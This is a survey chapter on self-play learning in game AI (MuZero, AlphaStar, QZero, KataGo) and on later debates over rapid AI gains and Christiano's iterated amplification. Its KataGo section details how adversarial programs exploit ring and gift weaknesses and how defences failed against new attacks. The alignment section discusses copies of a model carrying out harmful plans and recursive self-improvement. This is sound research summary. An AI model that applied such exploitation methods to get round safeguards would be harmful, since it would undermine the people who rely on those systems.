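AlphaZero's search still consulted the rules at every imagined move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a neural network. Their program, MuZero, plans in three steps:

1. A representation function turns the recent positions into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands for the present situation.
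2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any points the move would score.
3. A prediction function gives a policy and a value for each hidden state.

Tree search then works much as in AlphaZero, except that it moves between hidden states instead of board positions. Training requires only that a hidden state lead to good predictions of the policy, the value and the reward, so it need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

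To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of a finished game and feeds in the moves that followed. It starts from one real position and predicts forward for five moves, without seeing the later positions. At each step k, training compares the predictions with what happened in the game and reduces the total error:

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), summed over k = 0 to 5, plus a penalty on large network weights

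The policy is trained to match the move probabilities that search produced at that point in the game, and in board games the value is trained to predict the final result. If the hidden state loses important information, such as which stones are about to be captured, predictions a few moves later will be wrong, and training will correct the state.

MuZero learned Go "without any knowledge of the game rules" only in the sense that its look-ahead search ran without them. It still played real games in a program that enforced the rules, determined the winner and supplied the legal moves in the current position. Beyond that position, the search could consider illegal moves or continue past the end of a game. MuZero learned not to expect illegal moves because they never appeared in the games it trained on.

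MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and was slightly stronger in Go with a smaller network. It still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules, when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the search about 100 times as long per move as in training. This is striking because small errors in MuZero's learned model might be expected to build up as the search goes deeper.

MuZero then went beyond board games to 57 Atari 2600 video games, which have no opponent in the same role as the player and award points during play. The program sees only the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best method, which doesn't search. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games.

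Once trained, MuZero gained less from longer searches in Atari than in Go. Its Atari score improved only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 passes per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the model may have been less accurate in Atari. But search still mattered during training. They also trained a version of the same network on Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience without any search. It improved more slowly than MuZero and levelled off at a much lower score. This is only one game, but the result agrees with the Hex experiments of Anthony, Tian and Barber.

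MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and close to zero in Venture and Pitfall. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must get through a long series of obstacles before earning any points, and random play also scored zero. MuZero probably never found a reward to learn from. If every attempt ends with the same score, every branch of the search looks equally good, and the network learns nothing from the search. Go doesn't have this problem because even a random game has a winner.

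### AlphaStar: hidden information and human replays

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. The game differs from Go in almost every way that matters to a search. Players act in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimated that their program AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each of thousands of steps.

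AlphaStar does not use tree search. Search would have required a model of a game in which much of the opponent's army is out of sight, and Vinyals and colleagues wanted to avoid the errors such a model introduces. AlphaStar therefore has no search-improved policy to imitate. It plays whole games, receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to better results than expected. This is closer to RLVR than to AlphaGo Zero's training.

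Learning from game results alone is hard in StarCraft because useful strategies can require a long series of correct actions. If a program that has learned to fight with ground units tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more games, so it learns to stop building them. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would have to use them competently by luck over thousands of steps.

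DeepMind used human games to get around this. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, all by players in roughly the top 22%. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of human players. The reinforcement learning that followed penalized it whenever its choices diverged from the imitation network's. In some training games, it also received extra reward for following a sequence of buildings and units taken from a human game.

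In the *Nature* paper, DeepMind tested how much each of these mattered. It trained several versions on one map, with one of the game's three races, and rated them on an Elo scale where a program that does nothing scores zero.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| The game's own "very easy" computer player | 418 |
| The game's own "elite" computer player | 603 |
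| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build sequences as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was weaker than the easiest opponent that ships with the game. Training it freely after imitation added only 84 points over imitation alone. Most of the later improvement came from keeping the program close to human play throughout training, whereas in Go human games had given only a head start of a few hours.

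This test doesn't prove that StarCraft is impossible to learn from scratch. Each version trained for 10 billion steps, while the full run would have processed about 190 billion at the training speed the paper gives. A longer run or better exploration might have got further without human games, but nothing in DeepMind's results suggests that the method was close to learning the game that way.

### The league

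Self-play is also difficult in StarCraft because the game's strategies often form rock-paper-scissors cycles. A program that trains only against its latest copy can learn to beat one strategy, forget how to beat another, and repeat this indefinitely. DeepMind addressed this with a league that kept frozen copies of earlier players as opponents and held almost 900 players by the end.

Three kinds of program trained in the league. The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to improve. They played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play, 50% against past players, and most of the rest against earlier opponents they could no longer beat. Main exploiters trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league. Whenever an exploiter found a successful attack or ran out of time, DeepMind added a frozen copy of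 it to the league. It then reset main exploiters to the imitation network every time, and league exploiters a quarter of the time, so that they would look for new attacks.

The main agents met their hardest opponents most often. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the league gave that opponent a weight of

(1 − x)^p

where p controls how strongly the league favoured difficult games. Take p = 1 and three opponents whom the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent plays them in about 7%, 36% and 57% of these games. An opponent it always beats gets no games at all. This gives the learner the supply of suitably difficult tasks that plain self-play provides in Go.

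Vinyals and colleagues found that plain self-play produced a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 from a mixture of self-play and games against past players. However, the self-play agent's win rate against the past opponent it did worst against averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture, so the ratings hid most of the forgetting. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824. Among the Protoss players in the finished league, DeepMind counted around three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

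During training, AlphaStar's value estimate also used information about the opponent's side of the map that the policy didn't receive. In a separate test, this raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%. Developers can do this only when they have access to the hidden information, which they do inside a game but seldom outside one.

The final version of AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with limits on its view and its rate of actions. It ranked above 99.8% of active players. Its best rating was 6,275, for the Protoss race. Vinyals and colleagues used the same formula to rate Dario Wünsch, a professional who had advised the project, at 6,334. Wünsch wrote that AlphaStar "doesn't feel superhuman". The online games didn't test AlphaStar against opponents who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

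### Learning Go without search

AlphaStar differs from AlphaGo Zero in too many ways to show what search alone contributes. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Its program, QZero, learned Go starting from random play, with no human games and no search in training or in matches.

QZero's network gives each of the 362 moves a Q-value, an estimate of the final reward if the player makes that move. The program plays against itself, picking moves at random but strongly favouring those with high Q-values, and stores the positions. Training later draws moves from this store and corrects the Q-value of each one by looking at the position that followed:

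target = r − Σ π(a′) · [Q(a′) − α log π(a′)]

Here r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends. The sum runs over the opponent's possible replies a′, where Q(a′) is a reply's value to the opponent and π(a′) is the probability of choosing it. The sum is subtracted because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The last term, with α set to 0.081, favors giving several moves a chance of being chosen.

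As an invented example, suppose the opponent has three replies with Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.5. QZero would choose them with probabilities of about 77%, 23% and under 1%, and the sum comes to 2.02. The target for the original move is therefore −2.02. If the network had rated that move at −1, training will lower its rating. In this way, information about who won passes back from the end of the game one move at a time. The program never explores a tree of alternatives, and needs the rules only to play and score its games.

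Training was difficult to start because the untrained network's arbitrary estimates also served as its training targets. In three attempts, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. Liu and Wang then added an initial phase in which the network learned directly from the results of finished games. All three attempts with this phase succeeded, because the network's estimates already reflected who actually won by the time it began learning from them.

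QZero trained for five months on seven consumer graphics cards and reached the rank of 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang convert to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. They describe this as comparable to AlphaGo, but they are comparing it with AlphaGo's raw network, rated about 2,200, rather than the full program that beat Lee Sedol. QZero is about 1,000 points weaker than AlphaGo Zero's raw network and at least 1,500 points weaker than leading professionals. These gaps are approximate because the ratings come from different pools of players.

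The result shows that a network can learn Go to a strong amateur level from scratch without search, but not whether superhuman play requires search. QZero used about 1,000 processor-days. The lower outside estimate for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run is 6,000, and the raw network rated 3,055 came from the much larger 40-day run. QZero was still improving steadily when Liu and Wang tested it. They think learning and search might be equally efficient for a given amount of computation, but they lacked the resources to find out. Until someone trains a program without search at AlphaGo Zero's scale, the MuZero and Hex comparisons are better evidence on efficiency, and both favour search.

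### What each removal cost

| Program | What it did without | Human games | Training hardware and time | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | Go's symmetries, tuning for each game | none | 5,016 TPUs, 9 hours | better than the best chess program |
| MuZero (board games) | rules inside the search | none | 1,016 TPUs, time not given | level with AlphaZero or slightly better |
| MuZero (Atari) | the same, plus an equal opponent | none | 40 TPUs, 12 hours per game | far above human testers in most games, zero in a few |
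| AlphaStar | search, full information, a short list of moves | 971,000 | 384 TPUs, 44 days | near a professional's rating |
| QZero | search | none | 7 graphics cards, 5 months | strong amateur |

AlphaZero gave up the symmetries of Go and needed more games as a result, but it lost no strength. In the preprint's Go run, it played 21 million games, over four times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run, though with half as many search passes per move.

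MuZero lost no strength in board games by searching without a simulator, but it still needed an enormous amount of real play. It used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the console's normal 60 frames per second. Training took only 12 hours because the games ran in parallel. A second version, which searched its old games again with the latest network, used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, but its median score was 731% instead of 2,041%. The loop could therefore still be far too slow for a robot or a company that had to gather its experience in real time, even if it used a learned model for planning.

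StarCraft required by far the most resources. AlphaStar used about 400,000 TPU-hours, roughly nine times as many as AlphaZero used for chess, and ran on newer chips. It also needed nearly a million human games, and it still didn't clearly surpass the best human players. The results don't show how much of the extra compute and data was due to the hidden information, the number of possible actions or the lack of search, because all three changed together.

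All of these projects kept automatic scoring. A program could determine who had won every game of Go, chess or StarCraft, and could read the score in every Atari game, with very little compute and no human judgment. MuZero still learned nothing useful in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where random play never reached a reward.

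## KataGo: cheaper self-play and the defeats it did not prevent

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero needed thousands of chips, and DeepMind did not publish the trained networks. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, uses the same cycle of search and training, but anyone can download, study or attack it. Its training run showed how quickly the computing power needed for the loop could fall. Later attacks showed that a program stronger than every human player can still lose to an opponent that a novice can beat.

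### A fiftieth of the computation

Facebook's ELF OpenGo, an open replication of AlphaZero, trained for about two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors, or 74 processor-years. Wu (2019) reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on at most 28 processors of the same type, or 1.4 processor-years. KataGo won 60% to 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo. Wu estimated that KataGo needed about a tenth of the computation of Leela Zero, a replication that volunteers trained over several years.

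KataGo started from random play and played 4.2 million games, almost as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. But most of its games took much less computation, partly because Wu noticed that the two training targets need different amounts of search. Each game gives the value estimate only one result to train on, so many quick games are useful. The policy needs deep searches because a shallow search rarely departs from the network's first suggestion. KataGo therefore searched a random quarter of its moves in full, with 600 passes at first and 1,000 later, and gave the rest only 100 to 200. Only the fully searched moves became training examples. Its moves averaged between 225 and 400 passes, compared with 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero.

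Another change gave the network more to learn from each game. A loss alone doesn't show where the mistake was, so KataGo also learned to predict the final score and who would own each point of the board. If it lost because it misjudged one corner, the error now showed up in its predictions for that corner.

To measure each change, Wu removed them one at a time in training runs of about two days.

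| Change | Needs knowledge of Go? | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick and full searches | no | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the wasted passes from the training target | no | 1.25 times |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | no | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | no | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and the owner of each point | yes | 1.65 times |
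| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | yes | 1.55 times |

The four general changes multiply to a factor of about 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones to about 2.6, or roughly 9 together, which leaves more than a factor of five unexplained. Wu suspected that the short runs understated the gains, since several changes helped more as training went on, and that engineering differences accounted for some of the rest. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it in three steps, and the tests did not measure the effect of this. By Wu's formula for computation, the first network needed about a twenty-fourth as much as the last.

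The general changes could carry over to other loops, so they matter more for how fast those loops might run. But the saving applies only to reaching ELF OpenGo's level. KataGo's training continued for years, and by 2022 its strongest network had used over 15,000 processor-days, about 30 times as many as the 2019 run.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, adapted the self-play loop to train a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random play and learned by tree search, but its opponent was always a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run this network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo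 without search, then moved to stronger versions and finally to versions that searched more deeply.

The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing, and so ending the game, in positions where the computer scoring rules gave the adversary more points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

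They trained a second adversary against the repaired program, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It found a weakness in how KataGo judges groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a connected group is captured when the opponent fills its last liberty (an empty point next to the group). The diagram shows an invented position, smaller than those in the real games. X is KataGo, O is the adversary and dots are empty points.

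```
O O O . O O O
O X X X X X O
O X O . O X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
O O O . O O O
```

The 14 X stones form a closed ring around five O stones. The ring has three liberties: the gaps at the top and bottom, and the empty point inside. O needs three moves to fill them, but X needs only one move, on the inside point, to capture the five O stones and give the ring enough room to survive. A human who counts liberties will play there in time. In the real attack, KataGo rates its ring as safe and plays elsewhere while the adversary surrounds it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

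Wu proposed an explanation in a 2023 comment on the blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly passed information between neighbouring points. It could count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This method works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating, and the network may count the same liberties two or three times. In the diagram, three liberties might look like six or nine. Wu found that breaking the ring usually removed the error, even if the inner group remained surrounded. He was over 70% confident that the main cause was the network's design combined with a shortage of examples.

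### Deeper search, human players and other programs

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but Wang and colleagues found no depth at which it was safe.

| KataGo's search passes per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games each, the last two figures could be off by more than ten percentage points. Even so, Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 passes, and 10 million would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Search helps less than one might expect, probably because the network that guides it also misevaluates the ring and gives low priority to the moves that capture the ring.

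The adversary used only 600 passes per move and won despite playing Go badly. Amateurs beat it, and so did novices when the researchers put it on the KGS server.

People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

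The adversary did worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers noted that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would rank among the world's best 250. But the adversary lost to this researcher, a self-described weak amateur. Wu also tested ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third replication, MiniGo, and found that all three misjudged them badly. The adversary's win rates were therefore probably low more because the attack was designed for KataGo than because the other programs handle such positions better.

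### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from positions in which the attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo using just 32 search passes per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 passes per move.

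Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later KataGo networks and tried two others. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. This resembles the use of exploiters in AlphaStar's league. In the second, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, to test whether convolution caused the vulnerability.

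| Defence | Attack from before the defence | New attack trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 97% at 4,096 passes | – |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | 0% | 56% at 65,536 passes |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | under 5% at 256 passes | 42% at 65,536 passes |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 passes | 78% at 65,536 passes |

The middle column gives the original adversary's win rate, except in the nine-round row, where it gives the win rate of the adversary from the preceding round. Each defence worked well against an existing attack but failed against a new one. All the new attacks in the table still used rings, varying their size and the stones inside them in ways a human would find no harder to handle. The last adversary of the nine rounds had used 26% as much computation as the KataGo version it attacked.

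The defences did make attacks harder. Another adversary beat the nine-round network in 81% of games at 512 passes but in only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had advanced quickly from weak searches to strong ones, but this one stalled. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports a similar pattern for KataGo's December 2023 network. A new ring attack beat it 65% of the time at 4,096 passes and 27% at 65,536.

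Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, which does not use rings. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, then cannot recapture because of Go's rule against repetition. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 passes, though deeper search defended against it better than against ring attacks.

There seems to be no published evidence that the weakness has since disappeared. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. In 2026, KataGo adopted transformer networks, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes as significantly stronger and less prone to misreading complicated fights. The earlier vision transformer's losses are a reason for caution, since it also played at the level of top professionals. Finding out whether the new networks still have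 the weakness would require training a new adversary against them.

### What the training games left out

KataGo had a perfect simulator and a reliable win signal throughout. If a training game reached a ring of stones and one side captured it, the result was correct. The adversary won its games under the rules, so this case differs from a language model gaming its grader.

Such games hardly ever occurred. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games, which would mean fewer than 4,200 of the 4.2 million in the 2019 run. An error confined to those games can lower the win rate in ordinary play by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so correcting it would have done little to improve the network's results. Self-play may also have hidden the error. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing an opponent with identical reasoning discourages exploration,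 and a copy that also evaluates the ring as safe is unlikely to attack it.

The gift attack supports this account. Wu observed in a comment on the forum version of *Beyond the Board* that the same arrangement of stones is common in real games and nearly always harmless. KataGo's predictions for these positions did not change when Wu changed the repetition rule, although the network received the rule as an input.

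Nine rounds of training on rings still left KataGo open to slightly different ones, so missing positions cannot be the whole explanation. The network learned to handle the examples without learning a rule for counting liberties that works on every ring. Wu pointed out that ring fights, like ordinary ones, vary in a vast number of ways, but that self-play explores only the ordinary ones thoroughly. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. However, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

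KataGo is still strong at Go, even though Pelrine beat it while giving it nine handicap stones. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, who received two handicap stones, worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5, as 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported from Hong Kong. Three games are weak evidence, but they suggest that the best human needs about two handicap stones to compete with KataGo under those conditions.

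A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objected that human champions might do no better if someone could query a perfect simulation of them millions of times. This is a fair objection about finding the attack, which required a frozen opponent and a great deal of computation, and which professionals and enthusiasts had not found in three years of using KataGo. The objection is less convincing about the mistake the attack exploits, because a human can learn to avoid it from a short explanation, while KataGo has not learned to avoid it from many thousands of games.

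So the loop can produce play far above human strength in the positions that come up in self-play, but leave elementary errors in other positions. Those errors almost never appear in ordinary play, but an opponent who knows about them can provoke them in nearly every game.

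## What has been argued from AlphaGo Zero since 2017

When AlphaGo Zero was published in October 2017, people were already arguing about how fast AI would improve once it approached human ability. That month, Eliezer Yudkowsky cited it as evidence for sudden gains, and Paul Christiano cited it as a model for keeping powerful AI under control. People revived both arguments in a new form after OpenAI released o1, because language models now had a possible substitute for tree search.

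### Yudkowsky and Hanson on sudden gains

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had earlier debated the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson doubted it. He expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies, which no single laboratory could replace. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the new program as evidence against this view. The argument runs roughly as follows:

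1. If Hanson is right, a program should need a field's accumulated knowledge, and parts from many suppliers, to make fast progress in it.
2. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries, and it played better than the programs that did.
3. One laboratory built it, from a single network and a fairly simple search.
4. Go programs went from having no real chance against a professional to far above human level in about two years, and no program redesigned itself along the way.
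5. So rapid gains need neither accumulated human knowledge, nor a market of suppliers, nor self-improvement.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI, but he pointed out that people had still taken centuries to learn the game. He thought Hanson's side would now have to assume that the world outside games holds many facts that even a very fast thinker learns slowly, and that an AI could not quickly absorb the facts people had already gathered. Yudkowsky wanted this written down as an assumption on which the world's survival might depend.

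Hanson replied within days. He accepted that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but said the dispute was about whether one small system could overtake everyone else combined, across tasks as varied as those of the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of the many simple, general tools in computer science that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He agreed that good design matters a great deal within a single tool, but argued that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools and spend most of their effort managing the complications. He therefore thought that one more tool was little evidence either way.

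A commenter objected that this tool had made a complicated combination unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than earlier Go programs without their hand-designed features, separate networks and random playouts. Another commenter, who leaned towards Hanson, said he would change his mind if there were a long record of AI systems gaining ability without becoming more complicated.

Language models now use one kind of network for work that Hanson expected to need many tools. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, lists achievements of AI systems that include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under an outside force, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates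 of progress now looks much too long. But the report also describes modern systems as networks surrounded by several stages of training, retrieval, outside tools and supporting software, so the complications remain.

Language models also weaken Yudkowsky's second premise as a general rule, because they start from an enormous amount of human writing. AlphaStar had already given a reason to doubt the premise, since without human games it was weaker than the easiest opponent supplied with StarCraft. But training on text also counts against Hanson's position, because it shows a single design absorbing within months much of what people have written down, which Yudkowsky said the other side would have to rule out.

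### Christiano's iterated amplification

Christiano was more interested in AlphaGo Zero's method of improvement than in its speed. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a reward, and nobody knows how to write a reward that captures everything people care about. AlphaGo Zero's policy instead learns to match the output of a search that improves on it. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano considered an improvement step that would make a model more capable without changing what it was trying to do. If developers had such a step, a model that started out aligned, meaning it tried to do what its developers intended, would remain aligned after any number of rounds.

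Iterated amplification would need an improvement step other than tree search, because a search for the best way to reach a simple goal in the real world could settle on a harmful method. Christiano thought that letting the model think for longer, or dividing a question among copies of it, might work instead.

Suppose a hypothetical model can answer only simple questions. When it meets a harder one, one copy splits it into four simple questions, other copies answer them, and the first combines the results. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, each of the four parts can be as hard as the whole question was before, so the copies together can answer a question made up of 16 simple ones. After five rounds, they can answer one made up of 4⁵, or 1,024.

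Errors multiply in the same way. If each simple answer has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, and no step catches mistakes, the chance that all 1,024 are right is

0.99^1,024 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 30,000. A real scheme would need copies that check one another's work, and the checking would have to improve along with everything else.

In 2018, Yudkowsky criticized the comparison with Go. He argued that tree search works as amplification because people understand how to feed the results of a short search into another search, and because an exact rule decides who has won. He said nobody has a similar account of how many copies of a limited thinker, each working briefly on part of a problem, could produce ideas that none of them could reach alone. He asked how copies that each ran for only a day, long enough to learn algebra, would invent an advanced method for training neural networks.

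To show how the loop could fail, he imagined a Go network that chooses slightly better moves if it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, let it run on from there, and repeat. If the original network stops improving after some number of steps, the loop will level off too, since no outside result enters the process to correct it.

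He also doubted that good intentions would survive dividing the work among copies. He adapted John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The room as a whole can do something that the person inside doesn't understand, and well-meaning copies could likewise carry out a harmful plan that none of them could see.

Christiano answered that he had never assumed that good parts make a good whole. He thought bad aims come from particular pressures during training, so he wanted to begin with weak models free of those pressures and combine them without introducing such pressures. He thought experiments should settle whether difficult thinking can be divided up this way, and he hoped to find small tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

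The two sides largely agreed on the comparison itself. A reply in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, apparently by Christiano, accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. A model consulting copies of itself has no check on its answers comparable to the result of a game.

The commenters also disagreed about how much safety would limit capability or slow development. Christiano had written in 2017 that the basic strategy had perhaps a 50% chance of eventually producing harmless agents as capable as the best of their kind. One commenter, who thought distillation would be the hardest step to make safe, gave only a 30% chance that a safe system of human-level ability would take at most ten times as long to build as an unrestricted one.

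Reasoning models think for longer, as Christiano suggested. However, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains them with a reward from a checker, and he had hoped to avoid using a reward. Their progress is evidence that amplification and distillation can make language models more capable, but it doesn't test his claim that the right kind of amplification would also keep them aligned.

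### Gwern on training data from reasoning models

In January 2025, four months after o1 appeared, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that most discussions of reasoning models had missed their main use:

1. A reasoning model sometimes reaches a right answer after a long and messy trace. A developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what is left, so that it finds the answer more directly.
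2. A model that searches well for even a short time can match a model hundreds or thousands of times larger. Its best traces are therefore like data borrowed from a much more advanced model.
3. Extra search on an unchanged model soon brings little, as Andy Jones's experiments with Hex suggested, so further progress requires a better model.
4. A developer may therefore gain more from using long reasoning to make training data than from selling it to customers.

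Gwern compared the progress from GPT-4o to o1 to o3 with the rise in AlphaGo's Elo ratings, and was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released its expensive o1-pro. If a model costs 1,000 times too much to run, its developer can keep it private and distill it into a better, cheaper successor. Outsiders might then never see the intermediate models, just as Go players never saw the networks from partway through AlphaZero's training.

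Gwern did not claim that this had already produced general intelligence. Training on problems with checkable answers might raise test scores once, and progress would then return to its old pace. To rule that out, Gwern wanted to see "far transfer", in which skills learned on such problems carry over to very different ones.

One commenter asked where the feedback would come from, since outside games they could think of few reliable sources beyond checks on simple programs and formal proofs. A longer search for the best summary of a book might even produce a worse one than the first attempt without anyone noticing.

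Others replied that final answers in mathematics are easy to check, but checking an answer by comparison requires somebody to know the right one. The first commenter's example was the number of distinct solutions of x³ + y³ + xyz = 0 modulo 17¹⁷. Somebody also suggested having a model judge which steps of a solution were likely to matter. The first commenter objected that a model cannot guide its successor beyond what it knows itself. For book summaries, one proposal was to automatically score each summary by how well a model could reconstruct the book from it, though this would favour summaries crammed with detail over ones that a reader would find useful.

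Another commenter noted that in laboratory biology, a model could produce hundreds of predictions a day that each take months to verify. The problem here is more the time verification takes than the quality of its results.

A correct final answer can also hide bad reasoning. The first commenter said that o1 had reached the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every problem of the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. Gwern replied that it would be a mistake to demand rigour too early. A developer has something to train on even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, but if every attempt must also be a valid formal proof, there may be no successes, and the loop never starts. MuZero had the same difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge. Gwern suggested letting the model solve problems in any way it could at first and requiring proper solutions later.

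Developers have since moved in the direction Gwern described. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after pre-training, which often consist of artificial reinforcement learning tasks and curated data, have begun to match or overtake pre-training as the largest use of computation. They also think it plausible that reasoning models already help create better training data for later ones. This supports the claim about where the computation would go, but not the hope that ability would keep climbing as AlphaGo's did.

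### Ord's ladder and its missing rungs

A month after Gwern, Toby Ord described the loop for language models as a ladder in the essay published by Forethought, starting with a model such as GPT-4o (M₀). Reasoning at length amplifies M₀, and training then produces M₁, which gives the amplified model's final answers without the reasoning. M₁ then reasons at length, M₂ is trained on its answers, and so on.

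Ord found this plausible for three reasons. Developers appeared to be running short of good text for pre-training, so they had a reason to look for other ways to use their computers. Each round of the loop might take much less time than a new pre-training run. And AlphaGo Zero had shown that a small team at a leading laboratory could use such a loop to far exceed the previous best performance. Ord thought that if the loop worked, it would arguably count as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities.

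Ord added that it was "not at all clear" whether this would work, and listed five ways it might fail, most of which were less of a problem in Go.

| How the ladder could fail | AlphaGo Zero's experience |
|---|---|
| Progress levels off early | It levelled off only far above human strength |
| Each new model needs many more parameters | The network stayed the same size throughout each run |
| Each round takes too long | A batch of 25,000 games took about 22 minutes |
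| The climb takes too many rounds | About 200 batches were enough to beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| Engineers need years to overcome the obstacles | DeepMind had already spent about two years on its earlier versions after beating Fan Hui |

The rounds were short because a computer could play and score games almost instantly. They would be slower for a language-model task that involves a day of programming, although many copies of the model can work in parallel. A network of fixed size was enough because Go is a bounded domain. A general model would have to keep absorbing skills in law, chemistry and everything else, and might outgrow its network much sooner. The Go result shows that this kind of improvement is possible when all of these conditions are favourable, but not how likely they are to be favourable elsewhere.

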